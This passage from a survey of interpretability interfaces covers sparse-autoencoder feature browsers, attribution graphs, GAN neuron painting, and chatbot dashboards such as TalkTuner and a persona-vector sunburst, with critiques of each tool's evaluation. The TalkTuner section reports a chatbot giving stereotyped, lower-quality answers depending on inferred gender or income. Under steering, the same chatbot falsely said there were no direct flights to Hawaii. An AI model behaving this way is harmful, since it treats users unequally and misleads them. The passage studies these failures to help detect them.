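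The fourth view is a feature page with an added chart for checking the label. The chart ranks sample texts twice, by how strongly they activate the feature and by how similar their meaning is to the label. If the label is good, the two rankings should roughly agree. For feature 983, one text activated the feature strongly but had little to do with the label, because it used "plant" to mean a factory. The user concluded that the feature mainly recognizes the word "plant" and associates it with vegetation. An ordinary list of top texts might have included the same passage, but the chart makes it easy to find.

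The last two views let the user test this, first by typing new text and then by steering. The user gave the model an unfinished sentence about visiting a very beautiful garden. Turning the feature up produced more text about plants, and turning it down shifted the text towards feelings and surroundings. This is evidence that the feature affects the output, but the prompt was a poor test of what the feature means, because a feature for vegetation and a feature for the word "plant" would both probably add plants to a garden. A prompt about car manufacturing, where "plant" can mean a factory, might have distinguished them.

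In the second example, the user made a finer distinction between two nearby features. The first responded to superhero names, and the second also seemed to concern heroes. The user typed in other names and found that the second feature responded to Harry Potter but not to Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend, so it was apparently about entertainment franchises.

Li and colleagues describe ConceptViz as "the first to visualize SAE-decomposed discrete semantic features from LLM representations". Taken literally, that is wrong, because Anthropic's browser did this in 2023, and ConceptViz gets its sample texts and labels from Neuronpedia. ConceptViz adds the route from a concept to a layer to a feature, and the check on labels. It engages seriously with interpretability methods by the 2018 standard, because each method's result feeds into the next and the user can intervene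 at the end.

ConceptViz's evaluation is much weaker than its design. Twelve computer science students with experience in language-model research spent 20 minutes on a guided task (finding the feature most relevant to "negative emotions") and 20 minutes exploring. Their average ratings ranged from 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5. The study didn't compare ConceptViz with Neuronpedia or any other tool, so it can't show that ConceptViz helps people find better features or find them faster.

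### Maps of features and rankings by error

The map in ConceptViz places each feature according to the text of its label. Two features with similar labels therefore appear close together even if their directions in the model are unrelated, and a feature with a wrong label appears in the wrong place.

*Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, a 2025 workshop paper by Yan, Liu and colleagues, presents SAE Semantic Explorer. The tool uses labels to find relevant features but compares the features by their directions. It retrieves only the features that match a prepared list of concepts, such as 1,448 everyday things in 53 categories, instead of showing all 65,000 or so features in a layer.

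It also adds a second kind of map, because reducing thousands of dimensions to two can separate features that belong together. The software sets a radius and picks features as centres until every feature is within that distance of a centre. Each centre and its neighbours form a "ball", which the tool draws as a node, and it links two nodes if they share a feature. In one case, the ordinary map separated two features about music albums that were each other's nearest neighbours, while the new map kept them in one node. Another node contained sugar, honey and bee, on the border between food and animals. A feature page can't show relationships like these. However, Yan and colleagues report no user study, and they acknowledge that the tool depends on the quality of the automatic labels.

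In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) present Concept Explorer, a tool for people who have no particular concept in mind. It maps features at several levels of detail. The top level shows a sample of representative features, and selecting some of them opens the region around them on the level below. In their only use case, they explored 36,864 features from one layer of SmolLM2, a small open model, and went from a large cluster of punctuation features to a rare one for dashes and list markers. This map also uses the labels to place features, so an isolated point could be a rare concept or a common one with an oddly worded label.

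SAEfarer, a tool by Kerrigan and colleagues, ranks a text classifier's features by how they relate to the model's mistakes. In their main example, the model sorts news articles into four topics. For each feature, the tool counts the model's right and wrong answers for each topic among the articles that activate the feature. A user can then ask for the features most associated with a particular mistake, such as labelling science articles as business. If 200 articles activate a feature and the model makes this mistake on 30 of them, the feature scores 15 per cent.

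This helps users decide which page to open, much as ActiVis did for groups of examples. However, a high score shows only that the feature and the error occur together. SAEfarer doesn't let users switch the feature off to see whether the error goes away.

Five PhD students who worked on interpretability each used SAEfarer on the news model for half an hour. Their usability scores averaged 79 out of 100. They found the rankings helpful but wanted to read whole articles, because they sometimes couldn't tell from a short excerpt whether the model or the dataset's label was wrong. An excerpt copied into the test box could also produce different activations, because the original activations had been influenced by text missing from the excerpt. Most of the students wanted to see every feature active on a given text, which Anthropic's browser had shown for its 25 texts in 2023.

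### Labels and the size of the dictionary

All four tools depend on the autoencoder, and one participant in the SAEfarer study said that the quality of the features would limit the tool's usefulness. The features also depend partly on the size of the autoencoder's dictionary, which researchers choose. According to *Towards Monosemanticity*, a single feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, became three more specific features in a larger dictionary. A user who searches for a concept may therefore find one feature or several. An address on Neuronpedia identifies a feature in a particular dictionary, and another dictionary for the same layer may have no exact equivalent.

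Labels based on the strongest activations can also be too narrow. Kerrigan and colleagues show a feature that activated most strongly on texts about nuclear weapons and more weakly on texts about international conflict in general. Another feature responded most strongly to the Space Shuttle and more weakly to the verb "shuttled". The same problem had appeared in the Deep Visualization Toolbox in 2015, with dogs' faces. Other labels are too broad. One in Concept Explorer covers file extensions, abbreviations and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal", so either the feature is polysemantic or the labelling model could not find what the examples had in common. One response, Semantic Regexes, replaces free-form labels with a more structured notation.

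*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) cites work by Heap and colleagues, who found that automatic labels scored similarly whether the autoencoder was applied to a trained network or one with random weights. Because a random network has learned nothing, a label that accurately predicts when a feature fires isn't enough to show that the feature is part of anything the model has learned to do. An interface also needs to test the feature's effects.

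### How an attribution graph works

Even an accurate feature page describes only one feature, but a model's answer usually depends on many features across several layers. Some features that are active on a prompt also have no effect on the answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) presents a method for drawing the features that affect the answer, and the connections between them, as an attribution graph.

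In each layer of a transformer, a block of neurons called the MLP comes after attention and processes each position separately. The method replaces the MLPs with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reproducing their own input. A transcoder's features can therefore stand in for the MLP's computation.

With the largest set of transcoders for an 18-layer model, the substitute chose the same next token as the original on only 50 per cent of test prompts, in a test that left out the easiest cases. To study a prompt closely, the researchers add the missing part of each MLP's output back as an "error", so that the final answer matches the original model's exactly.

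The nodes in the graph are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the possible next tokens. An edge from a source s to a target t has this weight:

A = aₛ × wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the source's activation, and wₛₜ is how much the target's input rises for each unit of that activation. The 2018 formula also multiplied activation by gradient, but it was approximate because a network's response isn't linear. Ameisen and colleagues make the direct effect of one feature on another exactly linear by holding the attention weights and some rescaling steps at their values on the prompt.

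The edges into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives input from a "Texas" feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5, a "capital" feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.4, and an error node that contributes 0.2. Multiplying each feature's activation by its weight gives edges of 1.5 and 0.8, so the total input, including the error node, is 2.5, and 60 per cent of it comes from "Texas".

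The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. The software keeps only the nodes and edges that most influence the answer, directly or through others. The default settings typically remove 90 per cent of the nodes and reduce the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20 per cent. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges remain, so the researcher groups features that seem to play the same role into "supernodes" and names them.

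Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version of the tools in May 2025, with an interface on Neuronpedia. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the interface's four panels. The first shows the whole graph. Clicking on a node lists its strongest connections in the second panel and opens its feature page in the third. Users can pin important nodes to the fourth panel, then group and name them. The software can then change the chosen features and rerun the model.

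This interface is the closest yet to a language-model version of the Labrador interface. Feature pages replace the generated pictures, attribution connects hidden layers, and grouping keeps the display readable. It also supports intervention, which the 2018 design lacked. Olah and Carter again co-authored the method paper, so the interface is better evidence of the 2018 ideas' influence than of their uptake in HCI. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind, all AI companies or research groups.

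### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known example is a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, without naming Texas. A model could identify the state first and then its capital, or it could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin, and it would output "Austin" in both cases.

Hanna and colleagues looked in Gemma-2-2b for an intermediate Texas step like the one Anthropic's researchers had found in their own models. They labelled the features by hand and found a group for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". On a matching prompt about Oakland, they found a group for California. On the Dallas prompt, they then multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their values on the Oakland prompt. The probability of Austin, originally the top answer, fell from 44.1 per cent to 8.7 per cent, and Sacramento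 became the top answer with 30.3 per cent.

This particular change followed from the graph, which makes it much stronger evidence than a drop in Austin's probability alone. But the intervention was extreme, since features of this kind never have negative activations on their own. The California features might also promote "Sacramento" directly, whatever the question. One could check by inserting them while the model processes a prompt that asks for a state's largest city. If they represent California, the answer should be Los Angeles.

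Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) fill part of this gap in *ADAG*, with an experiment on the Dallas prompt in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The model originally gave Austin a probability of 96.5 per cent. When they switched off a group of neurons associated with capital cities, the top answer became "Texas", at 93.4 per cent. The model seemed to stop after the first step, from Dallas to Texas. Switching off a group associated with Dallas and Texas reduced Austin to 52.7 per cent and raised Oklahoma to 22.1 per cent. These results are hard to explain if the model only associates Dallas with Austin.

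Arora and colleagues used ordinary neurons instead of learned features for this. They cite earlier research that found circuits of neurons to be about as compact as circuits of autoencoder features. This finding weakens the case for autoencoders, but it isn't a reason to show users single neurons, because the readable unit in this work is a group of neurons that do similar things on a particular set of prompts.

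### Automating the labels

Naming the parts of a graph takes one to two researcher-hours, according to Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. Birardi and Paulo cite around two hours for an experienced person. Few people will do this for a hundred prompts, so researchers tend to draw conclusions from one or two. Three systems from 2026 try to solve this problem in different ways.

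Patel and colleagues use the simplest method for grouping features. GPT-5 mini, a language model, describes each feature from five example texts and the words the feature promotes. It then sorts the descriptions into named groups and makes a final pass to merge or drop some of them. This costs about $0.05 for a small graph and $0.60 for a large one.

The test used 100 two-step questions about capitals, half with a US state as the hidden step and half with a country. The system produced a group for the right state or country in 97 cases and missed it in two. In the remaining case, the pruned graph contained no features for the hidden step. However, GPT-5 mini also saw the prompt and the model's most likely answers, so it could have inferred a label such as "Texas" from them. The more convincing result is that switching off the groups lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling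 their activations raised it.

On 15 graphs that people had annotated, the automatic groups were about as coherent as the human ones. A language model read a description of each group and tried to pick out one of the group's features from ten candidates. It succeeded 80.8 per cent of the time for automatic groups of similar size to the human ones, 66.6 per cent for the human groups and 22.1 per cent for random groups. Language models wrote the descriptions and did the judging, which may have favoured groups made by a language model. On arithmetic problems, the automatic labels were too coarse to capture structure researchers already knew about.

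Birardi and Paulo observe how each feature behaves on several related prompts and use fixed rules to assign it a role. One feature responded to the word "is" in the Dallas prompt and looked like a detector for that word. On other prompts it also responded to "the" and "as", always just before the word "capital", so they labelled it "Say (capital)" under their rules. A researcher can check which rule produced a label and change that rule, which isn't possible when a language model proposes the label.

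To test the groups, they tried to make Gemma-2-2b answer "Austin" to questions about cities in the other 49 states:

| Features they changed | Questions redirected to Austin, out of 49 |
|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 |
| Human-labelled groups for Texas | 38 |
| Most influential features, ignoring labels | 6 |
| Random features | 0 |

The automatic and human groups performed about equally well. The comparison only partly tests human labelling, because people had labelled only the Texas graph, and the features for the other 49 states always came from the automatic system. Across all 2,450 pairs of states, the automatic groups produced the intended capital 72.8 per cent of the time. In other subjects, the rate was 77.8 per cent for book authors, 41.7 per cent for company founders and 18.9 per cent for painters. These are best-case figures, because the researchers tried several combinations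 of groups and a range of strengths for each pair. They did the same for the random features.

In three of the four subjects, changing random features suppressed the original answer more than changing the labelled ones did, but didn't produce the intended new answer. In an interface with a steering box, a user who turns down a "Texas" feature and sees "Austin" disappear may therefore conclude that the label is right, when changing random features could have had the same effect. A better interface would ask the user to predict the new answer before showing it, and would show the result of a random change for comparison.

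The third system, ADAG, measures how words in the prompt influence each neuron and how the neuron influences possible answers. It groups neurons whose influences are similar across many prompts, then has language models describe what in the prompt affects each group and how the group affects the answers. Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with one expert's for eight groups that people had chosen. They scored the descriptions by having another model use them to predict the influences, then correlating its predictions with the measurements. ADAG scored about the same as the expert on the prompt descriptions (0.774 and 0.779) and higher on the answer descriptions (0.812 and 0.648), but it could keep the best of 20 attempts.

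Automation could also change what people use the graphs for. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia, had a language model choose 10 that looked interesting, and read those themselves. They considered two of the 10 worth reporting. In one, a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North" activated features for rivers before any mention of water, and the model being studied continued the sentence with "Fork of the Flathead River". This work is closer to reviewing a shortlist than to tracing a circuit, so it needs a different interface from the four-panel one.

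### What the graphs leave out

The hand-labelled Dallas graph is the standard demonstration of the method, yet Birardi and Paulo calculated that only 30 per cent of the prompt's influence on the answer passed through its 21 labelled features. Their automatic version raised this to 53 per cent by using 458 features. A diagram with five neat boxes is much easier to understand, but it is neat partly because it leaves things out, and users can't tell how much is missing unless the interface shows a percentage like these.

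Graphs also yield satisfying insight for only about 25 per cent of prompts, according to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on Anthropic's method. Published examples such as Dallas therefore make graphs look more informative than a new user will usually find them. Each graph also covers a single prompt, and Hanna and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to combine several graphs to explain how a model does a task in general.

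The method's largest known gap is that it doesn't explain attention. It holds attention weights fixed, so a graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a model completing the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but "National" hardly appears to matter. They guess that "National" mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph can't represent.

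Researchers at OpenMOSS have since added attention to the graphs, and Neuronpedia began offering their version for a small Qwen model in April 2026. According to Lin and colleagues, triangular nodes now represent attention features, alongside the circles for transcoder features. Selecting a triangle lists the pairs of features that contributed most to the model's attending from one position to another. Users can therefore investigate why the model attended to a particular position, which they couldn't do with the original graphs, but they have to learn a second type of node and feature page.

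## Interfaces that turn internal features into controls and gauges for users

Neuronpedia's steering box helps researchers check what a feature means. People can also use steering to get a result they want, such as a tree in a picture or a chatbot that no longer responds as if they were teenagers. Few of them would search through 426,000 features, so the designer has to pick a few internal units, name them, and turn them into controls or gauges.

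### Finding the units that draw trees

In November 2018, eight months after *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) looked for such units in networks that generate images. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator is trained to tell these from real photographs. The team examined generators trained to produce images of churches, kitchens, conference rooms and other scenes. The layer they studied most closely had 512 units, each with a map of where in the image it was active.

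To find out what a unit represented, they had a separate model label each part of the generated images as tree, door, sofa and so on. Their software enlarged the unit's map to the size of the image, kept the area above a threshold, and compared this with the area of each object:

IoU = pixels in both areas ÷ pixels in at least one of them

IoU stands for intersection over union. If a unit is active over 50 pixels, trees cover 70, and the two areas share 40 pixels, then together they cover 80 and the IoU is 40/80, or 0.5. In a generator of dining rooms, one unit matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, material and angle.

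Measuring the overlap across many images can correct mistakes people make by looking only at the top examples. People who saw the 20 images that most activated one living-room unit called it a sofa detector. The software checked 1,000 images and labelled it "ceiling", because the unit was often active on ceilings outside the top 20.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether a unit causes the object to appear, since overlap doesn't show this. They set units to zero and measured how much of the object disappeared, then set the same units to a high value and measured how much of it appeared. Objects usually depended on several units, so the team searched for the set with the largest combined effect.

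Researchers removed most of the people, curtains or windows from generated conference rooms by switching off 20 units, using a different set for each type of object. Tables and chairs only got smaller or sparser. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms. The researchers suggested that a generator has less freedom over objects that define a scene, and nearly every bedroom in its training data would have had a window.

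Inserting door units on a building made the generator draw a door whose size, angle and style suited the wall. The same change in the sky or on a tree usually had no visible effect, because later layers suppressed it. The team didn't know how those layers did this.

The researchers also spent about ten minutes picking out 20 units that seemed to cause visual glitches. When they switched these off, human raters preferred the new image to the original 72.4 per cent of the time. Switching off 20 random units gave 49.9 per cent, as expected if the change made no difference. This comparison is much better evidence that removing the chosen units improves images than a few attractive before-and-after pictures would be.

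### Turning units into brushes

GANPaint, the demo on the project page for *GAN Dissection*, has buttons labeled "door", "brick" and so on, each of which controls a set of 20 neurons. The user picks a button and scribbles on a generated image. Bau told MIT News that this was one of the first times computer scientists had been able to "paint with the neurons".

Bau, Strobelt and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior*, give the calculation behind a brush stroke. For each unit and position, it is:

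new activation = (1 − α) × old activation + α × s × p

Here α sets how much of the old activation is replaced, p is the unit's average activation for the chosen object, and s is the strength the user selects. α might be 1 under the brush, and it is 0 everywhere else. If α is 1 and p is 4, a strength of 1.5 raises a tree unit's activation from 1 to 6, and a strength of 0 sets it to 0. The layer has only 8 by 8 positions for a 256 by 256 pixel image, so the smallest possible stroke covers a square 32 pixels wide. The remaining layers fill in the detail.

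The 2020 version also edits users' own photographs, which is harder because the generator can't reproduce most of them exactly. A generator trained on churches, for example, drops the people and cars. The researchers left the early layers unchanged, since these determine which objects appear and where, and adjusted the later ones until everything outside the brush stroke matched the photograph. This took up to 30 seconds per edit, so the interface showed a rougher preview in the meantime.

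A group of 206 online workers compared the finished edits with those from other methods. They preferred the result without the adjustment only 37.4 per cent of the time. But they chose the result of one standard image-blending method 47.2 per cent of the time, so the advantage over existing tools was small. The workers judged how realistic the pictures were, and the comparison did not test whether people find neuron brushes easier to use than ordinary editing software.

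The brushes could also leave distorted shapes behind, like chair legs when a user tried to erase all the chairs from a room. The researchers attributed this to entanglement, where the same internal units affect several things at once.

### Paint with Ember

*Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* (2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire, introduced Paint with Ember, which applies the idea to diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator. The tool works on one early layer of SDXL-Turbo, a 3.5-billion-parameter model. The model determines the main elements of the scene in this layer, which divides the image into a 16-by-16 grid of patches.

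A sparse autoencoder rewrites each patch's state using a dictionary of 10,240 features. Hundreds of these may be active across one image, too many to paint with, so the software groups them using non-negative matrix factorization. Goodfire took this step from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which had used it to keep a display readable. In Paint with Ember, the groups are also the controls. A user can paint with a group called "galloping horse", drag it across the canvas, erase it, or open it and change the mixture of features inside. In one example, changing the mixture turns a sailing boat into a ship with large sails.

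Goodfire found that grouping features could improve quality as well as convenience. No single feature represented a whole cat's head, and painting with only the strongest feature in the "cat head" group produced a strange creature, while painting with the full group produced a cat. Some features represented actions instead of objects. When a user painted the "squaring up to fight" feature between two animals, the animals turned to face each other and bared their teeth.

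Paint with Ember does well on all four interface questions from the start of the report, and it follows the 2018 design most closely. Its labels are the weakest part. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, named each feature after seeing three pictures generated from it, and Goodfire says the pictures and names are often misleading for features that mark a position, such as the corners of the image. Goodfire also says user testing led it to restrict the text prompt to style, because prompts and brush strokes could conflict, but it gives no numbers from these tests.

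### Hidden Layer Interaction, as fiction and as software

HCI researchers arrived at a similar idea through speculative design. Grabe and Zhu (2023) call *Hidden Layer Interaction* a design fiction, meaning that it describes an imagined product to explore what using it might be like. The imagined user "pulls up" one layer of an image generator and sees feature visualizations of its neurons, which show edges in one layer, textures in another, and whole objects in a third. Adjusting a texture works like adjusting the exposure of a photograph, and the user learns what the neurons do by watching the image change.

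Grabe and Zhu proposed this system without building it. They cite *GAN Dissection* but argue that people using existing tools still interact through the model's inputs or outputs. That fairly describes what the user sees in GANPaint, where the canvas is the finished picture and the neurons are hidden behind a button. It was already possible to change neurons by hand, though, so the new part of the proposal was to show the layers on the screen.

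A later pictorial (an illustrated paper), also titled *Hidden Layer Interaction*, describes a working prototype built on a GAN that generates fashion images. *Hidden Layers* (Grabe, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, 2025) presents an interactive installation. Its co-authors include David Bau, who also co-wrote *GAN Dissection*.

*From Prompts to Patches* (2026), a six-page paper in CHI's extended abstracts, is another conceptual paper. It offers designers a vocabulary for working with the insides of models, and argues that treating AI as a humanlike conversation partner keeps designers away from how it works. *Into the Hidden Layers* (2026), a workshop on the same subject, took place in London in July 2026 as part of ACM Creativity and Cognition. Its call for papers explicitly distinguished working systems from speculation, inviting both technical "material investigations" and speculative "interaction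 imaginaries". It also asked for failed attempts, which is a good idea because most published examples in this area are successes.

Artists have tools of this kind too. Metacreation Lab's *2026 Online Workshop Series* included a session on "model bending", in which people use an open-source plugin to alter an image generator's activations and see what glitches result. Artists who want surprises can use these controls without working out what each unit means, which is a hard problem in interpretability.

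GANPaint let people paint images by controlling a network's neurons more than seven years before CHI published a proposed vocabulary for doing so. A lack of demand may explain some of that delay, because text prompts improved a great deal in the meantime and most people can describe what they want, such as a tree, in words.

### What a chatbot infers about its user

It is hard to describe what a chatbot has assumed about you, especially if you don't know that it has assumed anything. The 2025 review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* suggests that a dashboard of internal features could help people spot errors or warn them when features related to safety become active. Two 2023 proposals had described such a dashboard, but neither tested one with users.

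*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents TalkTuner, a dashboard for the open model LLaMa2Chat-13B. The dashboard shows what the model has inferred about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

TalkTuner gets these readings from linear probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state x, multiplies each number by a learned weight from a list θ, and adds up the results. It then converts the total to a probability:

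p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x·θ))

The real states contain 5,120 numbers, but suppose a state had only two, (3, 2), and the probe for "college education" had the weights (1, −0.5). The weighted sum would be 3 − 1 = 2, which gives a probability of 88 per cent.

Training a probe requires conversations with people whose attributes are known. Chen and colleagues had no suitable set, so they generated 13,900 conversations with language models playing the users. GPT-4's guesses about the imagined users' attributes, based on the text, mostly matched the assigned labels. It couldn't judge education reliably, so the team reported no agreement figure for that attribute.

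To take a reading, the software adds an unfinished sentence after the user's message, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and applies the probe to the last word. The software leaves this sentence out when the model generates its actual reply. The gauge may therefore show a guess that the model would produce if prompted, whether or not that guess affects the reply.

To let users change the model's assumptions, the team trained a separate set of probes on the end of the user's message, without the extra sentence. They used the weights of these control probes as steering directions. They tested both sets of probes on 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. For each question, they steered the model in opposite directions, for instance towards "male" and "female", and asked GPT-4 to match each answer to its intended user, which guessing would get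 right half the time.

| Across the four attributes | Reading probes | Control probes |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy at identifying the attribute | 94–98% | 91–96% |
| Steered answers that GPT-4 matched correctly | 80–93% | 93–100% |

The control probes were slightly worse at reading the attributes but better at changing the answers. A designer could use one vector for both a gauge and a slider, as in the cheerfulness example, but these results suggest that the best vector for reading an attribute may not be the best for changing it. TalkTuner uses both kinds of probe, which makes the gauge and the control each work better, but the gauge and the control labelled "gender" then refer to slightly different things inside the model.

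### The TalkTuner study

In a study of TalkTuner, nineteen people, most of them students or researchers, asked a chatbot for advice on an outfit for a friend's birthday party, a trip itinerary and an exercise plan. They did one task with an ordinary chatbot, one with a dashboard they could only view, and one with a dashboard they could also control.

After six turns of conversation, the dashboard was right about users' age, gender and education 78 per cent of the time on average. Averaged over all turns, it was right more often for men (70.4 per cent) than for women (58.6 per cent). One man noticed that the chatbot kept suggesting dresses, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot's model had classified him as a woman. The dashboard is supposed to measure the model's classification, and it apparently did so correctly here, although the classification was wrong. The 78 per cent figure is therefore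 only an indirect check on the dashboard, because it counts accurate readings of a mistaken model as errors.

Nearly half the participants used the dashboard to find biased answers. One asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, set socioeconomic status to low, and got eight days, which Chen and colleagues had not expected. Three people got more detailed answers after setting gender to male.

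An experiment like this shows how the model behaves when someone pushes its state along a chosen direction. Poorer users might get the same treatment in real conversations, or the push might change the state more than any real conversation would. One could check without steering, by writing conversations that differ only in the user's stated income and comparing the itineraries.

Participants said they wanted to see the model's assumptions (6.11 out of 7 on average) and to use the controls (6.00). Five found it uncomfortable to see a machine's guesses about them, and seven worried about privacy, although some also thought it better to know. Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to whether its assumptions about them were accurate. Trust also fell when people discovered stereotyped answers. One woman who got better answers as a "male" user said it made her sad that these settings "didn't actually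 match my profile".

The participants were few and highly educated, and Chen and colleagues intended TalkTuner to start discussions about design. The study can't establish how often ordinary users would find real bias, but it shows that some people will run their own experiments when an interface makes this easy.

### Persona vectors and the sunburst

The 2023 proposals also included showing the chatbot's model of itself. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) tried a similar idea in *Neural Transparency*, for people designing their own chatbots. A designer writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before any conversation, and the interface predicts the chatbot's resulting personality.

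The predictions use persona vectors, which are differences between average activations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that software can produce one from nothing more than a written description of a trait, and can then use it for either monitoring or steering. For empathy, Karny and colleagues proceeded like this:

1. A language model wrote five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair asking for compassion and the other for detachment. It also wrote 40 questions about situations such as a friend losing a job.
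2. Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, answered every question under every prompt, which gave 400 answers.
3. Another language model discarded answers that didn't show the intended trait.
4. The software averaged the activations for each group of answers and subtracted the detached average from the compassionate one to get the persona vector, b.

To score a new system prompt, the software takes the state a at the prompt's last token and measures how far it extends in the direction of b:

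s = (a · b) / ‖b‖

With b = (−1, 2) and a = (1, 3), a · b is 5 and the length of b is √5, so the score is 5/√5, or about 2.24. This operation is called projection. The researchers then rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1, using prompts designed to make each trait as extreme as possible.

The interface shows the results as a sunburst, a ring of wedges that extend further outwards for stronger traits. Desirable traits such as "empathetic" are on a green part of the ring, risky traits such as "sycophantic" (flattering the user or telling them what they want to hear) are on a red part, and neutral traits are on a grey part.

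To check the scores, Karny and colleagues had a language model write system prompts that asked for each trait at levels from 1 to 5. The requested level explained 73 to 90 per cent of the variation in the scores for empathy, toxicity and three other traits, and about 56 per cent for sycophancy. It explained 34 per cent for hallucination (making things up), which makes that gauge the least reliable, though it would be among the most useful. The test shows that the scores reflect what a prompt asks for, but not that they predict how the chatbot will behave over a conversation, which is what a designer needs to know.

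### More trust and the same chatbots

Eighty people recruited online each wrote a system prompt for an emotional support chatbot and predicted the chatbot's traits. About half then saw the sunburst chart, while the others saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone had ten minutes to chat and could go back to revise the prompt.

The participants' predictions differed significantly from the scores for 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic. But their predictions rose and fell with the scores for every trait, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. So people could tell reasonably well which prompts would produce more empathy, but misjudged how much. The size of that error depends on how the researchers scaled the gauge. Its maximum comes from the most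 extreme prompts a language model could write, so a participant's "8 out of 10" may not match 0.8 on the gauge. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that their conversion between the two may have exaggerated the errors.

People who saw the sunburst rated it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness, but they tried about as many different prompts as the other group (1.64 on average, compared with 1.58) and made chatbots with similar traits. They were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour, but they trusted their chatbots more (5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13).

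This extra trust is hard to count as a benefit. Trust helps people when it matches how trustworthy a system is, and here the two groups had built similar chatbots. The increase may still have been justified if emotional support is an easy task, most of the prompts were fine, and the sunburst gave people good reason to stop worrying. Testing this would require giving some people a chatbot with a serious flaw and seeing whether the sunburst lowered their trust. TalkTuner's users did lose trust when they found stereotypes, which is more encouraging than a general increase.

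The evidence that the sunburst raised trust at all is also weak. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.042), and it was one of several comparisons. The group that saw the sunburst had reported slightly higher trust before seeing it, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

### Following a whole conversation

A system prompt sets a chatbot's initial behaviour, which can then drift as people talk to it. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, the same team (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) built a version that recalculates six traits after each user message, just before the model replies. A second panel plots how one trait has changed over the conversation. After each message, a note such as "Behavioral Swing: Empathetic" names the trait that has changed most since the previous message.

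In this study, 246 people each had two ten-minute conversations, the first without a display. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned 81 people to no display, 85 to a fixed sunburst based on the system prompt, and 80 to the version that kept updating. Some talked to a helpful assistant and others to a character willing to play any role. Afterwards, participants rated each trait from −10 to +10. The researchers then measured calibration error, the distance between these ratings and the model's average scores during the conversation.

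Error was about a third of a standard deviation lower with a display than without one (d = −0.36). It was also lower with the updating display than with the fixed one, by a similar amount (d = −0.32), but only on the main measure and not when the researchers compared ratings with the scores at the start or end of the conversation. The benefit came mostly from the role-playing character, whose scores varied more. People without a display became more trusting and more confident in their predictions over the study, while people with one did not, which is a better pattern than in the 2025 study.

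But the measure has a serious problem because the right answers are the same scores that the display shows. Someone who looks at the empathy gauge for ten minutes should be better at saying where it pointed. Karny and colleagues reply that participants had to form an overall judgement from many readings. That is true, but the judgement is still about the gauge. The study shows that people can read and remember the display. Whether they also understood the chatbot better depends on whether the scores accurately describe its behaviour.

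In one of the paper's cases, a participant asked the role-playing character for advice on making friends and getting into audiobook narration. The participant found the character "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The model's empathy score was negative on every turn, so the study recorded the largest possible miss on that trait. Karny and colleagues agree that the replies read as supportive on the surface. The activations may have reflected a coldness that didn't show in the text, but it seems at least as likely that the gauge was wrong.

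In two other cases, empathy scores were low while people asked about practical matters such as retirement savings. So the score may partly measure whether a conversation is about feelings, regardless of the chatbot's attitude. In the first session, people's ratings after ten minutes of talking to the chatbot were further from the scores than their initial predictions had been. Karny and colleagues take this as a sign that people misjudge models, but it could also mean that the scores describe the replies poorly. Independent raters could help settle the question by reading the transcripts without seeing the scores.

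### Side effects and small models

Controls that change a model's internal state can change more than their labels suggest. When asked about getting to Hawaii, LLaMa2Chat suggested both direct and connecting flights. After Chen and colleagues set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights. A user might expect "low" to produce cheaper suggestions, but the control also made the chatbot state something false. TalkTuner also steers each attribute as if it were independent of the others, although a model may well associate education with income.

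GANPaint's users can see the leftover chair legs and undo the stroke. Users who steer a language model have no such visual cue, because a false statement about flights looks just like a true one. An interface could make these errors easier to notice by showing the steered and unsteered answers side by side and highlighting factual claims that differ.

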